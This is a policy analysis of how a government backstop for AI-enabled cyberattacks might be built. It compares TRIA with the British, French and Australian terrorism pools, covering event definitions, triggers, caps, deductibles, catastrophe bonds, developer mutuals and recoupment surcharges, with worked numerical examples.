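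FDD would let the Treasury set most of the numbers because the cyber market is still small and changing. It also opposes varying the deductible or co-payment according to who the attacker was or how strict the insurer had been with its customers. Insurers do not currently price by type of attacker, and FDD wants insurers rather than officials to judge which security measures work.

To take part in the program, insurers would have to limit two exclusions so that they could not undermine it by excluding more and more attacks. They could apply a war exclusion only to major combat between states within a clear geographic area, and an exclusion for infrastructure failures only to substantial disruption of an essential service across an area. The infrastructure exclusion could still exclude a long regional blackout, one of the main losses a backstop for AI-enabled attacks would exist to cover.

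US cyber premiums were $9.46 billion in 2025, so a trigger set at 50% of premiums would be about $4.7 billion, more than 20 times TRIA's. That might be reasonable for one incident, but it would not work as a yearly total. Ordinary claims came to 53% of premiums in 2025, so the backstop would have opened in a year without a catastrophe.

If the 2026 version means a yearly total, the trigger has to be much higher. Adding a $4.7 billion incident to a normal year's $5 billion of claims gives about $9.7 billion, or 103% of premiums. If it still means a single incident, someone has to decide where the incident begins and ends.

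### When 400 attacks are one event

That decision is difficult even for famous attacks. FDD gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging tool. Many unrelated attackers exploited it, yet people commonly call it one incident. In 2021, state-linked groups were the first to exploit a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email servers, and criminals followed. WannaCry and NotPetya were separate attacks in 2017 that relied partly on the same leaked hacking tool.

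Large sums can depend on the answer. Suppose 400 operators run the same control software, and attackers exploit the same flaw at all of them between October and February. Each operator has an insured loss of $1 million, so the total is $400 million, twice TRIA's trigger.

Three groups carry out the attacks using the same AI model, and they hit 170, 140 and 90 operators. Of the 400 attacks, 190 happen before the new year and 210 after it, and 140 fall within the busiest 30 days. Investigators can prove that the attackers used the model in 150 of the attacks but not in the other 250, where the attackers ran a downloaded copy and left no records with a developer.

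| What makes attacks one event | Largest group of operators | Losses counted | Is the $200 million trigger met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same flaw | 400 | $400 million | Yes |
| Same attacker | 170 | $170 million | No |
| Same model, if investigators could see every use | 400 | $400 million | Yes |
| Same model, with proof | 150 | $150 million | No |
| Same 30 days | 140 | $140 million | No |
| Same calendar year | 210 | $210 million | Only in the second year |
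| Within 12 months of the first attack | 400 | $400 million | Yes |

TRIA could produce several of these results, even if the attackers' motives met its definition of terrorism. If the Treasury treated each break-in as a separate act, it could not certify any of them, because a $1 million loss is below the $5 million minimum for certification. No losses would then count towards the trigger. If it treated each group's campaign as one act, it could certify all three and add their losses together, but only within a calendar year. Insurers could then get federal help with the attacks in January and February, but not with those from October to December.

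Counting by flaw seems the most natural choice here because the victims have the flaw in common, and engineers can usually check whether an attacker exploited it. But it can split a single wave of attacks into many events. Suppose a new model finds 20 flaws within a month, and attackers exploit each one at 20 operators. The total loss is still $400 million, but counting by flaw divides it into 20 events of $20 million each, even though the same model led to all of them.

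Counting losses by model has the opposite problem. A popular model might help with thousands of unrelated crimes in a year, from fraud against a dentist to an attack on a port, and adding them together would treat routine losses as a catastrophe. Payment would also depend on evidence of which model was used, which attackers can easily withhold.

Lawyers would fight over any of these definitions. After September 11, the World Trade Center's leaseholder argued that the two plane strikes, 17 minutes apart, were separate events, each with its own policy limit of about $3.5 billion. In 2004 juries decided that the attack was one event under some insurers' wording and two under others'. The attacks in the example took five months, so the number of events could be even harder to settle.

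The parties also won't always want the same definition of an event. Insurers would want to combine attacks into one event to pass a trigger, but they might prefer to split them if the backstop had a separate cap for each event and losses ran to tens of billions. FDD's expert board would at least be a single place to settle the question, but insurers would be the ones to request rulings, so they could choose which cases to bring. The government should be able to request rulings too.

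For AI-enabled attacks, a yearly total avoids much of this trouble. It would count losses from the 20 flaws together without requiring proof of which model the attackers used. A rolling 12-month period would also avoid splitting a campaign that runs past the new year. The main objection is that the backstop might pay for a gradual rise in ordinary ransomware. A trigger near 100% of premiums would leave that rise to private insurers, who can recover by raising their prices. Even the 30-point rise in the loss ratio that CyberCube considers possible would bring claims to only 83% of premiums.

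### Setting the trigger too low or too high

A low trigger can push private cover out of the market. Insurers pay nothing in advance for TRIA's protection, so a private reinsurer that charges for the same protection cannot compete. TRIA's trigger is $200 million a year. US insurers pay that much in cyber claims in about two weeks, so a cyber trigger at the same level would be met by mid-January. The deductibles would still keep the government from paying most claims, but the trigger would not distinguish a catastrophe from a normal month's losses.

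The $400 million in the example is less than a month of ordinary US cyber claims. Private insurers as a group could pay it, and it would hardly justify public money. If each operator lost $25 million, the total would be $10 billion, and the same disputes over definitions would matter much more.

A high trigger mainly hurts small insurers. Under TRIA, a large insurer with $5 billion of eligible premiums has a $1 billion deductible. Losses that exceed this deductible also exceed the $200 million industry trigger, so the trigger makes no difference to that insurer. But if the small insurer with the $10 million deductible has $60 million of claims and the industry's total is $150 million, it receives nothing, even though its loss is larger than a year's premiums in those lines. With the 2015 trigger of $100 million and the program's other current terms, it would receive $40 million.

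Raising the trigger saves taxpayers little in a very large attack, because the industry's losses would exceed both the old trigger and the new one. But it removes help for small insurers when the losses from a medium-sized attack fall heavily on a few of them. The Treasury's rules allow it to collect data on this effect and on what small insurers pay for private reinsurance.

FDD would let some of those companies fail. It argues that if an insurer's customers all fall victim to ransomware while the rest of the market has a normal year, the insurer priced the risk badly and should bear the loss. That is reasonable for a company that ignored its customers' weak security, but harsher on a small mutual that insures one state's water utilities, all of which bought their control systems from the same supplier. The mutual may have checked its customers carefully and still have no way to spread its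 risk among them. If the trigger were several billion dollars, the mutual would have to buy private reinsurance, join a pool with other insurers, or sell less cover.

### What happens above the cap

TRIA's $100 billion cap limits total insured losses, including the insurers' own share. Since insurers pay their deductibles and 20% of the rest, the federal bill for one year is always less than $80 billion. Neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible pays for losses above the cap, so policyholders bear them, even if they paid for full cover.

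The Treasury divides the available money by setting a percentage. According to FindLaw's copy of the regulation, insurers apply this percentage to what they would have owed under each policy without the cap. Suppose insured losses reach $125 billion, every insurer has met its deductible, and no claims have been settled yet. The percentage is then 80%, so a factory with a $10 million claim gets $8 million.

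Under the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Application of pro rata share*, the reduction does not apply to claims that an insurer has already settled in full. If insurers had settled $40 billion of claims before the Treasury set the percentage, $60 billion would remain for the other $85 billion of claims. The factory would get about $7.1 million, while a neighbor that had the same loss but settled earlier would keep its $10 million. The reduced payment ends the insurer's liability, so the factory could not sue for the rest.

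This could be particularly unfair after a cyberattack. A business that replaces a few damaged computers can settle its claim quickly, but a hospital or utility may need months to work out how much income it lost. The operators with the longest outages could therefore receive the smallest share of what they were owed.

Insurers would not know at first how much to pay. The U.S. Treasury's rule on the cap, *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, clarifies how insurers should handle claims right after an attack that is likely to exceed the cap, before the Treasury can set the percentage of each claim they would pay. The law gives the Treasury 15 days after an attack to tell Congress whether it expects losses above $100 billion, but that estimate could be badly wrong for malware that is still spreading.

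The government will reimburse insurers only if they tell customers about the cap when they offer, sell and renew a policy. Customers still won't know from this how much they would receive. If insured losses reached $240 billion, as in the nuclear scenario that the Treasury once gave insurers, policyholders would get about 42% of their insured losses. A bank that lent against an insured power station has to allow for a partial payout.

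Removing the cap would not necessarily give policyholders more. Insurers would owe 20% of losses above their deductibles with no upper limit, and some might become insolvent. Policyholders could be better off with a guaranteed 42 cents on the dollar than with a full claim against an insolvent insurer. The cap also lets insurers calculate the most they could lose, which makes it easier for them to sell the cover.

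It is less clear that a cap limits the cost to the public. FDD expects that tens of billions of dollars in damage would lead to federal disaster aid even without a backstop, and points to the loans Congress gave businesses during COVID-19. The cap sets only what the government must pay automatically. After a larger attack, Congress would decide about the rest under great pressure from hospitals and utilities that had received only part of their insurance payouts.

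FDD's 2025 memo treats an incident of $50 billion or more as outside the program because it would need a special government response. If that means the program would pay nothing at all, insurers would get help after a $49 billion attack but none after a $51 billion one, and they would have to hold capital for the losses they most need to pass on. A program that kept paying its share of the first $50 billion would avoid this.

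FDD defends the limit partly by assuming that a truly catastrophic cyberattack would amount to an act of war. That assumption may have been fair when only governments could carry out such an attack. It weakens as AI models give criminal groups some of the same abilities, because these groups could then cause a loss above $50 billion to which no war exclusion applies.

It is also unclear who would owe the money above the cap. The 2025 memo describes a limit on what both the government and insurers would pay, as under TRIA. The 2026 comment recommends a cap on total federal liability, which might leave insurers liable for everything above it. If Congress capped only the federal share, insurers would again need capital against the largest losses, and the backstop would do much less to make cover cheaper.

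## Deductibles, co-payments and layers of capital

Once losses pass the trigger, TRIA divides each insurer's losses between the insurer and the government. If P is the insurer's premiums in the covered lines in the previous year and L is its losses from certified attacks this year, its deductible (D) and the government's payment are:

D = 0.2 × P

Government's payment = 0.8 × (L − D)

The payment is zero if L is below D. The insurer bears the deductible and a co-payment of 20% of its losses above the deductible.

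### How TRIA treats concentrated losses

Suppose an attack costs three insurers $18 billion in total.

| Insurer | Premiums | Losses | Deductible | Government pays | Insurer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 billion | $12 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion | $4 billion |
| B | $5 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | $1.6 billion | $1.4 billion |
| C | $20 billion | $3 billion | $4 billion | $0 | $3 billion |
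| Total | $35 billion | $18 billion | $7 billion | $9.6 billion | $8.4 billion |

B and C have the same losses, but C gets no help because its premiums, and therefore its deductible, are four times B's. A loses more than a year's premiums and gets two-thirds of its losses back.

The federal bill therefore depends on both the size of the losses and how they are spread among insurers. If the three insurers had lost $7 billion in proportion to their premiums, each would have lost exactly its deductible and the government would have paid nothing. If B had borne the whole $7 billion, the government would have paid $4.8 billion.

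The same pattern appears in the U.S. Treasury's 2026 exercise, in which terrorists attack data centers in Virginia and a large cloud provider. Insurers estimated their losses at $14.6 billion, including about $12.9 billion on cyber cover.

| Type of insurer | Share of eligible premiums | Losses | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger US insurers | 78% | $4.2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Foreign insurers without a US affiliate | 6% | $5.6 billion | $1.5 billion |
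| Captives | 5% | $4.7 billion | $2.2 billion |

Small insurers, which collect the other 11% of premiums, did not have to answer. The larger US insurers have combined deductibles of about $51 billion, so the government would pay them nothing if their losses were spread evenly. It pays $1.1 billion because some of them lose far more than others.

Captives collect 46% of the federal money. A captive may insure only the large company that set it up, so it has little premium income, a small deductible and a potentially enormous loss. Sartain (2025) told Congress in written testimony that TRIA deductibles range from under $1 million to over $1 billion.

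### Pool Re's layers

In the Treasury's exercise, private reinsurers would pay about $4.1 billion of the losses, under contracts each insurer had arranged for itself. In Britain, Pool Re also buys private reinsurance for all its members, and the government lends money only after several other layers are exhausted. Pool Re's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–2026* (2026) gives the size of each layer at the end of March 2026.

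| Layer, from the bottom up | Size | Running total | Part of a £5 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' deductibles | £0.45 billion | £0.45 billion | £0.45 billion |
| First part of Pool Re's fund | £0.45 billion | £0.90 billion | £0.45 billion |
| Private reinsurance and a catastrophe bond | £2.85 billion | £3.75 billion | £2.85 billion |
| Rest of Pool Re's fund | £6.99 billion | £10.74 billion | £1.25 billion |
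| Past payments to the Treasury, held to Pool Re's credit | £2.37 billion | £13.11 billion | None |
| Treasury loan | Unlimited | | None |

After the $18 billion (about £13.5 billion) attack on insurers A, B and C, the British Treasury would return the £2.37 billion and lend roughly another £0.4 billion, whereas under TRIA the US government pays $9.6 billion. The comparison slightly favours Pool Re because it assumes that every member's losses reach its deductible. If the attack hit only a few members' customers, the bottom layer would be smaller.

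Pool Re has also had 33 years to build its fund, during which it has paid £634 million for 13 certified attacks. A new pool for cyberattacks would start with no fund. For its first decade or so, the government would have to pay as soon as losses exceeded the members' deductibles and whatever private reinsurance the pool could buy.

In the bottom layer of France's pool, GAREAT, members share large commercial risks, so an insurer contributes even when an attack hits a competitor's customers. Between that layer and the state guarantee, GAREAT has €2.3 billion of private cover, including a €100 million catastrophe bond.

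Australia's layers differ at the top, where the government's guarantee stops at A$10 billion. ARPC pays the first part of a loss from its own assets and buys private reinsurance above that to protect the rest of them in a severe attack. It met 35 reinsurers before its 2026 renewal and says it buys reinsurance only where it is good value.

### Testing how much risk the market will take

A pool that asks reinsurers for quotes every year finds out how much risk they will accept and at what price. Pool Re's private reinsurance cost £52.2 million in 2025–26, a little under 2% of the amount covered. The risk-adjusted price fell 14% at the March 2026 renewal. Artemis' *Pool Re completes renewal of £2.75bn retrocession placement* reports that 65 reinsurers took part, on three-year contracts.

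If reinsurers are keen to sell cover, the pool can buy more of it or start the government's layer higher up. Refusals or very high prices are some evidence that the private market has reached its limit. Schernberg's report for the Geneva Association recommends that the state cover only the layers of loss that private markets cannot bear, and annual quotes from reinsurers are a practical way to find where those layers begin.

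Reinsurers' quotes are informative only about the layer they are asked to cover. Pool Re's private cover starts when losses reach £0.9 billion and ends at £3.75 billion, and most of the pool's own fund pays for losses above that. Reinsurers' willingness to cover that layer does not show that they would cover losses between £13 billion and £16 billion, where the government's money is at risk. A pool could ask for quotes on that higher layer too, even if it did not intend to buy.

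The terms also matter for cyberattacks. Pool Re's reinsurers cover physical damage, such as burned-out transformers, that attackers cause by remote digital interference. In 2026 they added cover for businesses that lose income without suffering damage, but only up to £25 million, less than 1% of the total. That limit may partly reflect how little of this cover Pool Re's members sell. Still, most businesses in a blackout lose income without suffering damage, and there is no sign yet that reinsurers would cover billions of pounds of such losses through a pool.

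### Which premium should set the deductible

An AI-enabled attack could lead to claims on cyber, property and liability policies at once. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) similarly notes that losses from AI systems that act on their own do not fit neatly into any of the usual lines of insurance. This makes it hard to choose which premiums to base the deductible on.

TRIA bases each insurer's deductible on its premiums from all the covered lines. Across all insurers, these premiums came to $327 billion in 2025, of which only $5.7 billion was for cyber insurance. An insurer that sells mostly property insurance therefore has a much larger deductible relative to its cyber business than a cyber specialist does.

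Suppose a general insurer has $10 billion of premiums, including $200 million for cyber. An attack costs it $1 billion on cyber policies and another $1 billion on property and liability policies. A specialist insurer has $200 million of premiums, all for cyber, and also loses $1 billion.

| Basis for the deductible | General insurer's deductible | Government pays it | Specialist's deductible | Government pays it |
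|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all premiums, as under TRIA | $2 billion | $0 | $40 million | $768 million |
| 20% of cyber premiums, with all losses counted | $40 million | $1,568 million | $40 million | $768 million |
| 20% of cyber premiums, with only cyber losses counted | $40 million | $768 million | $40 million | $768 million |
| 100% of cyber premiums plus 5% of the rest, with all losses counted | $690 million | $1,048 million | $200 million | $640 million |

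The TRIA rule gives the general insurer almost no reason to sell cyber insurance, because the backstop would rarely help it. The second rule is far too generous, since the general insurer's property losses count towards meeting the deductible but its property premiums are not used to calculate it. The third rule treats the two companies' cyber losses equally and leaves out their other losses. It would also lead to disputes over whether a transformer destroyed by hackers counts as a cyber loss or a property loss.

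The last rule is probably the best of the four. Every line whose losses count also adds to the deductible, but cyber premiums count for more because cyber policies are more exposed. The percentages are invented, and a real program would need to set them from modeled losses. If the backstop counted all cyber claims over a year, a deductible of 20% of cyber premiums would be too low, because ordinary claims alone were 53% of premiums in 2025.

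A deductible based on premiums also falls when insurers cut prices to compete, even if they cover the same risks. Eligible cyber premiums fell from $6.2 billion in 2024 to $5.7 billion in 2025. If the deductible had been based on cyber premiums, the government would have taken on more of the risk because insurers were charging less for it. Basing the deductible on policy limits or a modeled loss would avoid this.

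Since April 2025, Pool Re's members have chosen their deductibles under a system based on exposure, with one deductible for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and another for all other terrorism. An insurer can therefore keep more of the risk of ordinary bombings, which it understands fairly well, without also keeping more cyber risk.

### Many deductibles at once

TRIA applies one deductible a year to each insurance group, however many attacks occur. An attack that continues into the next year costs the group more because a second deductible applies. A group with a $2 billion deductible that lost $2 billion in December and another $2 billion in January would receive nothing, but it would receive $1.6 billion if both losses fell in the same year.

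The larger danger is that every insurer has to pay its deductible in the same month. Based on 2025 premiums, the deductibles of all the insurers in the program total about $65 billion. The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the U.S. Treasury, and reinsurers paid about two-thirds of that. Insurers might get less help with their deductibles today, because only 31% of the terrorism reinsurance they buy, excluding captives, covers the deductible. The other 69% covers co-payments above it.

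An attack on widely used software could also leave reinsurers paying many insurers at once, and Leung and colleagues warn that the failure of a widely used AI model could do the same. An insurer can rely on reinsurance to cover its deductible only if the reinsurer can pay all of those claims.

Large general insurers could probably survive one year of this, since a fifth of annual premiums is a heavy but not extraordinary loss. Specialists are in more danger, mainly because of the co-payment. The deductible is a fixed share of an insurer's premiums, but the co-payment grows with the size of the attack. The cyber specialist in the example would owe a $40 million deductible and $192 million in co-payments, which together exceed its premiums for the year.

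A backstop for cyberattacks could therefore limit each insurer's co-payments, for example to half of its annual premiums. Co-payments give insurers a reason to keep the cost of claims down, so Congress would have to weigh the limit against the weaker incentive for insurers that reach it. It would be better to base the limit on an insurer's capital than on its premiums, because two insurers with equal premiums may have very different amounts of money to lose.

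### Cyber catastrophe bonds

Private money could also come from investors. When an insurer issues a catastrophe bond, investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets. The insurer pays the investors interest, known as the coupon. If a specified catastrophe happens, the insurer gets some or all of the money. Otherwise the investors get it back when the bond ends, often after three years. Because the money is already set aside, the insurer avoids the risk that a reinsurer will go bankrupt in the same catastrophe.

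The first cyber bonds sold to a wide group of investors appeared in late 2023, and their triggers varied. AXIS raised $75 million and Beazley $140 million with bonds that pay out based on the insurer's own losses. A $50 million bond from Swiss Re pays out based on losses across the industry, and Hannover Re's $13.75 million bond pays out if there is a cloud outage.

An insurer can rely most on a bond tied to its own losses, but investors have to trust its underwriting and wait for its claims to develop. Industry losses are easier for outsiders to check, though they may be low in a year when one insurer does very badly. An outage can be measured within hours, but a bond triggered by one covers only one kind of attack.

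Insurers placed $1.3 billion of cyber bonds in 2025. If those bonds had all paid out in full in the Treasury's exercise, they would have covered about a tenth of the $12.9 billion in cyber losses. In practice they would have covered less, because each bond protects only the insurer that issued it.

The reinsurance market has no general shortage of capital. Catastrophe bonds and similar investments supplied about $118 billion of the world's $805 billion of reinsurance capital in 2025, according to a broker's estimate that the U.S. Treasury cites. Investors like hurricane bonds because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. A cyberattack that closed a major cloud provider would probably also hurt share prices, so investors would lose money on cyber bonds and shares at the same time.

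If claims are still coming in when a bond ends, the insurer can also usually keep the investors' money until the total is clear. That matters for attacks like PHP2Shell, where Coalition expected claims to arrive weeks after the break-ins.

Pool Re's experience with terrorism bonds suggests that investors can get used to an unfamiliar risk, but slowly. It issued its first bond in 2019, for £75 million, and by April 2026 it had £200 million outstanding. The latest sold at a lower coupon than before, despite a war in Iran at the time. A cyber pool that issued bonds every year might build up a useful layer the same way, but it could not count on raising several billion dollars at the start.

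### Bonds for AI catastrophes

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds themselves. The bonds would pay after a court decision, a measurable event, or a set amount of AI-related losses across the industry. They could also combine triggers, so that a technical failure moved the money into escrow and a court later decided whether to release it. (Reti runs a company that measures AI risk.)

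Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year on average. Because the risk is new and hard to model, investors would want an extra return of four to six times that amount:

Coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support between $350 million and $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think this could grow to $3–5 billion within years if regulators required it or investors gained confidence.

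The initial amount is small next to the grid attack described earlier, which caused $20 billion of losses, $6 billion of them insured. At these prices, $5 billion of cover would cost $500–700 million a year, five to seven times what Pool Re pays its reinsurers per dollar of cover. The 2% expected loss is only a guess. If investors put it at 4%, the same formula would give a coupon of 20% to 28%.

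Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might be, but investors could also stay away because they cannot model the risk, or because they already own too many AI shares, which would probably fall sharply after an AI disaster. Some investors could offset that exposure by betting against technology companies, but doing so adds to the cost.

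Bonds that pay a developer's legal liabilities would have the same weakness as a liability backstop when attackers use an open-weight model. If the backstop reinsures victims' policies, the insurers or their pool should issue the bonds, with a trigger based on the attack and its cost.

### A mutual owned by developers

The developer-owned mutual that Trout and colleagues suggest could collect money from its members in advance, or bill them after a disaster, as happens under the Price-Anderson Act. Collecting in advance is more dependable, because an attack that led governments to restrict AI models could cut the developers' income just as the bills arrived.

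Suppose five developers each paid $200 million a year into a mutual. Before expenses and investment income, the mutual would need six years without a claim to collect the $6 billion that insurers owed after the grid attack. If an attack happened in the second year, the mutual would have at most $2 billion and would have to borrow the rest or ask its members for it.

Shipowners have insured themselves through mutuals, known as protection and indemnity clubs, since the nineteenth century. Afroze, in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, takes them as a model for insuring harm by AI agents. West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2026/27*, from one of these clubs, describes how they divide a large claim:

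| Part of the claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| Next $90 million | All the clubs in the group |
| Next $2.25 billion | Reinsurance that the group buys together |
| Next $1 billion | Further reinsurance for very large claims |

Most of the protection against a very large claim therefore comes from reinsurance rather than from pooling among the clubs. The clubs insure thousands of ships, which rarely all have accidents in the same year. An AI mutual, sometimes described as a source of capital, would have a handful of members selling similar products, and one new way around safeguards might work on several of those products. The mutual would need outside reinsurance even more than the clubs do, and might find it harder to get.

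A mutual could still be useful as a layer between the insurers and the government. Congress could require it to pay a fixed share of the losses from any qualifying attack, whether or not investigators had identified the model. Victims' insurers would then get the money quickly, but developers with good safeguards would pay for attacks that used other companies' models. If the mutual paid only when investigators had traced the attack to a member's model, the charge would be fairer but the layer would be much less reliable. A mutual might also check its members' safety practices, which is a separate reason for having one.

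### Raising deductibles so that public cover shrinks

Congress has made TRIA less generous over time. The deductible was 7% of premiums in 2003 and is now 20%. The government's share of losses above the deductible was 90% at first. It later fell to 85%, and the 2015 law reduced it to 80% in stages (Congressional Research Service, 2022).

Under the 2003 terms, the government would have paid $14 billion of the $18 billion that the attack cost insurers A, B and C, including $1.4 billion to C. Under the current terms, it would pay $9.6 billion, almost a third less, and C would get nothing.

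The deductible also rises without any new law when premiums grow. Eligible premiums grew from $291 billion in 2023 to $327 billion in 2025, which raised the industry's combined deductibles from about $58 billion to $65 billion. Part of that increase only reflects inflation, because the buildings and payrolls that insurers cover have also become more expensive.

But the federal terrorism insurance program has not come close to ending. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* notes little apparent success in developing a long-term private solution. Private terrorism reinsurance has grown. Official studies put the available amount at $6–8 billion in 2014, while insurers other than captives reported buying $76.6 billion of cover for a single loss in 2023. The figures do not measure quite the same thing, and the second adds up contracts that would never all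 pay out after one attack. The Reinsurance Association of America told the U.S. Treasury that current levels of private cover depend on the federal program continuing. Reinsurers will cover deductibles and co-payments because the government limits how large these can get.

Raising deductibles also has drawbacks. GAO warned that changing the deductible, co-payment or trigger could affect the availability and price of terrorism insurance. It also found that federal exposure depends less on the deductible or co-payment than on the industry's aggregate retention, which determines how much the government has to recover after an attack.

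Pool Re has instead used prices to encourage higher deductibles. Its *Note for Members on changes to Scheme Documents* (2024) sets a minimum deductible for each member and offers a lower premium to those that choose a higher one. Pool Re expected to adjust its prices so that fewer members would choose the minimum over time. Members' combined deductibles rose from £275 million before the change to £452 million in April 2025, and to £536 million a year later. TRIA can't offer such a discount, because insurers pay nothing in advance for federal cover.

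The percentage increase is large, but the £261 million that members have added is only about 2% of the £13.1 billion that would be used before the British Treasury's loan. Members also took on higher deductibles while terrorism losses were low and reinsurance was getting cheaper. It is unknown how many would keep them after a major attack.

For AI-enabled attacks, a fixed timetable for raising deductibles would be risky because the threat may grow faster than private capital. If the timetable doubled the deductible over ten years, the deductible might reach its highest level just after a new model had made attacks much easier. But if Congress left every increase to a future vote, insurers could lobby against each one, and TRIA's history suggests they would often succeed.

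A rule based on private quotes might work better. Each year the program would ask reinsurers and bond investors to price the next slice of losses, say from $10 billion to $12 billion. If they offered to cover it below a set price for three years in a row, the government would stop covering that slice, and insurers would have to buy private cover or keep the risk themselves. If private capital later withdrew, the government could cover the slice again at the next renewal. The price would need to be set carefully, because reinsurers that wanted the government to keep covering the slice could quote high.

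## Paying for the backstop: fees in advance and recoupment afterwards

Insurers pay nothing in advance for TRIA's protection, so the Treasury can recover its costs only afterwards, by adding a surcharge to commercial insurance policies across the country. Pool Re instead collects premiums every year, whether or not there is an attack.

### How TRIA recovers its payments

Recoupment depends on the industry retention, which is roughly how much of a year's terrorism losses Congress wants insurers and their customers to bear between them. The text of the act that the House Financial Services Committee reprints defines it as the lesser of a set sum (S) and the year's total insured losses (L). The Treasury has to recover whatever part of the retention insurers have not already borne through deductibles and co-payments (R), and it has to collect 140% of that amount:

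Amount to recoup = (the lesser of S and L) − R

Surcharges = 1.4 × amount to recoup

If R is larger than the retention, nothing has to be recouped. The retention is the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over the previous three years. For 2026 it is $58.7 billion, according to the Department of the Treasury's *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2026 Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2025).

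Insurers A, B and C had $18 billion in losses from the attack and bore $8.4 billion of that themselves. Since $18 billion is less than the set sum, the retention is $18 billion and the Treasury has to recoup the full $9.6 billion it paid. It collects 1.4 times that, or $13.44 billion. The extra $3.84 billion works like interest plus a fee for the cover, charged after the loss.

Insurers collect the surcharge as a percentage of each premium and pass it on to the Treasury. It applies to commercial property and casualty policies in general, so a business pays even if it refused terrorism cover. Collecting $13.44 billion would take 4.1% of one year's eligible premiums, which were $327 billion in 2025. C's customers would pay about $820 million and A's about $410 million, although A received $8 billion from the government and C received nothing.

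### Why the largest attacks lead to smaller surcharges

Suppose an attack causes $100 billion of insured losses, of which insurers bear $40 billion and the government pays $60 billion. If the set sum is $50 billion, the Treasury must recoup only the $10 billion difference between that sum and the insurers' share. It collects 140% of that difference, or $14 billion.

The table uses the same $50 billion set sum and assumes that insurers always bear 40% of the losses.

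| Insured losses | Insurers bear | Government pays | Amount to recoup | Surcharges | Government's net position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $10 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion | $21 billion | Gains $6 billion |
| $50 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion | $42 billion | Gains $12 billion |
| $75 billion | $30 billion | $45 billion | $20 billion | $28 billion | Loses $17 billion |
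| $100 billion | $40 billion | $60 billion | $10 billion | $14 billion | Loses $46 billion |

For losses up to $50 billion, the retention grows with the losses, and policyholders repay everything the government paid. Above $50 billion, the retention stays fixed while the amount insurers must cover keeps growing, so less of the retention is left to recoup. Policyholders therefore pay three times as much in surcharges after a $50 billion attack as after a $100 billion one.

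There is some logic to this, because the industry has already lost $40 billion in the larger attack and a heavy surcharge would fall on businesses while they were rebuilding. But under TRIA the government reliably recovers its money only after attacks that the private market might have come closest to handling alone.

How much the Treasury must recoup depends heavily on the set sum. At the 2019 level of $37.5 billion, the Treasury would not have to recoup anything after the $100 billion attack. At the 2026 level, it would have to recoup $18.7 billion and collect $26.1 billion.

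The formula could also cause trouble if claims arrive slowly after a cyberattack. The Treasury must publish an estimate of total losses within 90 days and update it at least once a year. If the first estimate were $45 billion, the surcharges would have to raise $37.8 billion. If the losses later turned out to be $90 billion, that target would fall to $19.6 billion, perhaps after businesses had already paid more than that.

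### Deadlines and discretion

Under current law, the Treasury has until 30 September 2029 to collect the mandatory surcharges for any attack since the start of 2024. For an attack in December 2027, the last month of the program, that leaves 21 months.

The House bill printed in the Congressional Record would postpone the collection deadlines by seven years but keep the abrupt jumps between them. The Treasury would have to collect all surcharges for attacks through the end of 2029 by September 2031. For attacks in 2030, it would have to collect only 35% by then and could collect the rest by September 2036. An attack in early 2030 could therefore lead to a much lower surcharge than one a few weeks earlier. The figures below are for the $50 billion attack and assume that collection starts in April 2030 and premiums stay at their 2025 level.

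| Date of attack | Surcharge until September 2031 | Surcharge for the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| December 2029 | 8.6% of premiums | None |
| January 2030 | 3.0% of premiums | 1.7% of premiums |

These dates seem to be based more on budget rules than on what businesses can afford. Congress estimates the cost of bills passed in 2026 over a ten-year period ending in September 2036, so the surcharges count towards the estimate only if they arrive by then. A backstop for AI-enabled attacks should instead allow a fixed number of years after each attack to collect the surcharges.

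The Treasury may also recoup anything it paid beyond the mandatory amount, and in the $100 billion case this excess is $50 billion. The Secretary has to consider the cost to taxpayers, the state of the insurance market, and whether small and medium-sized businesses can afford their insurance. These discretionary surcharges have no deadline and no extra 40%, but they cannot exceed 3% of premiums a year. That is about $9.8 billion at 2025 premiums, and at that rate recovering the $50 billion would take a little over five years.

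After an attack that large, a Secretary might well decide not to try to recoup more than the mandatory amount, so taxpayers should not count on getting more. Many businesses would probably be short of money, and every consideration except the cost to taxpayers would then favor waiting.

### Paying in advance

Pool Re's members pay it premiums for reinsurance, and Pool Re pays the Treasury for the public guarantee. If Pool Re has to borrow from the Treasury, it must repay the loan from its future income.

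British policyholders have already paid for much of the losses from a large attack through these premiums, so Pool Re would need to borrow little after the $18 billion attack. But the duty to repay is less reassuring for very large loans. If Pool Re borrowed £20 billion and could spare £500 million a year, repayment would take 40 years even without interest.

Charging fees in advance can also leave the government better off if no disaster occurs. Trout and colleagues report that the Price-Anderson system for nuclear accidents has brought the government modest net revenue.

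For a cyber backstop, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies prefers recouping the money afterwards to charging insurers premiums in advance, at least for the first decade or two, because nobody has enough data to set premiums accurately. If an attack came early, the government would have to raise premiums sharply, which would feel much like recoupment anyway. If no attack came, insurers would have paid premiums with money they could have used to support more policies. The foundation accepts that premiums spread the cost more evenly, pay for the program's staff, and make the backstop look less like a giveaway.

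FDD proposes recouping the money over a long period through a capped surcharge on cyber policies, and expects the program to come at "virtually no cost to the taxpayer". That is hard to believe because the cyber market is small. A 5% surcharge on the $9.46 billion of US cyber premiums in 2025 would raise $473 million a year. If the government had paid out $9.6 billion, borrowed at 4%, the interest alone would start at $384 million a year, and repayment would take more than 40 years. A 10% surcharge would cut this to about 13 years, and market growth would also shorten repayment, but businesses might buy less insurance if it cost 10% more.

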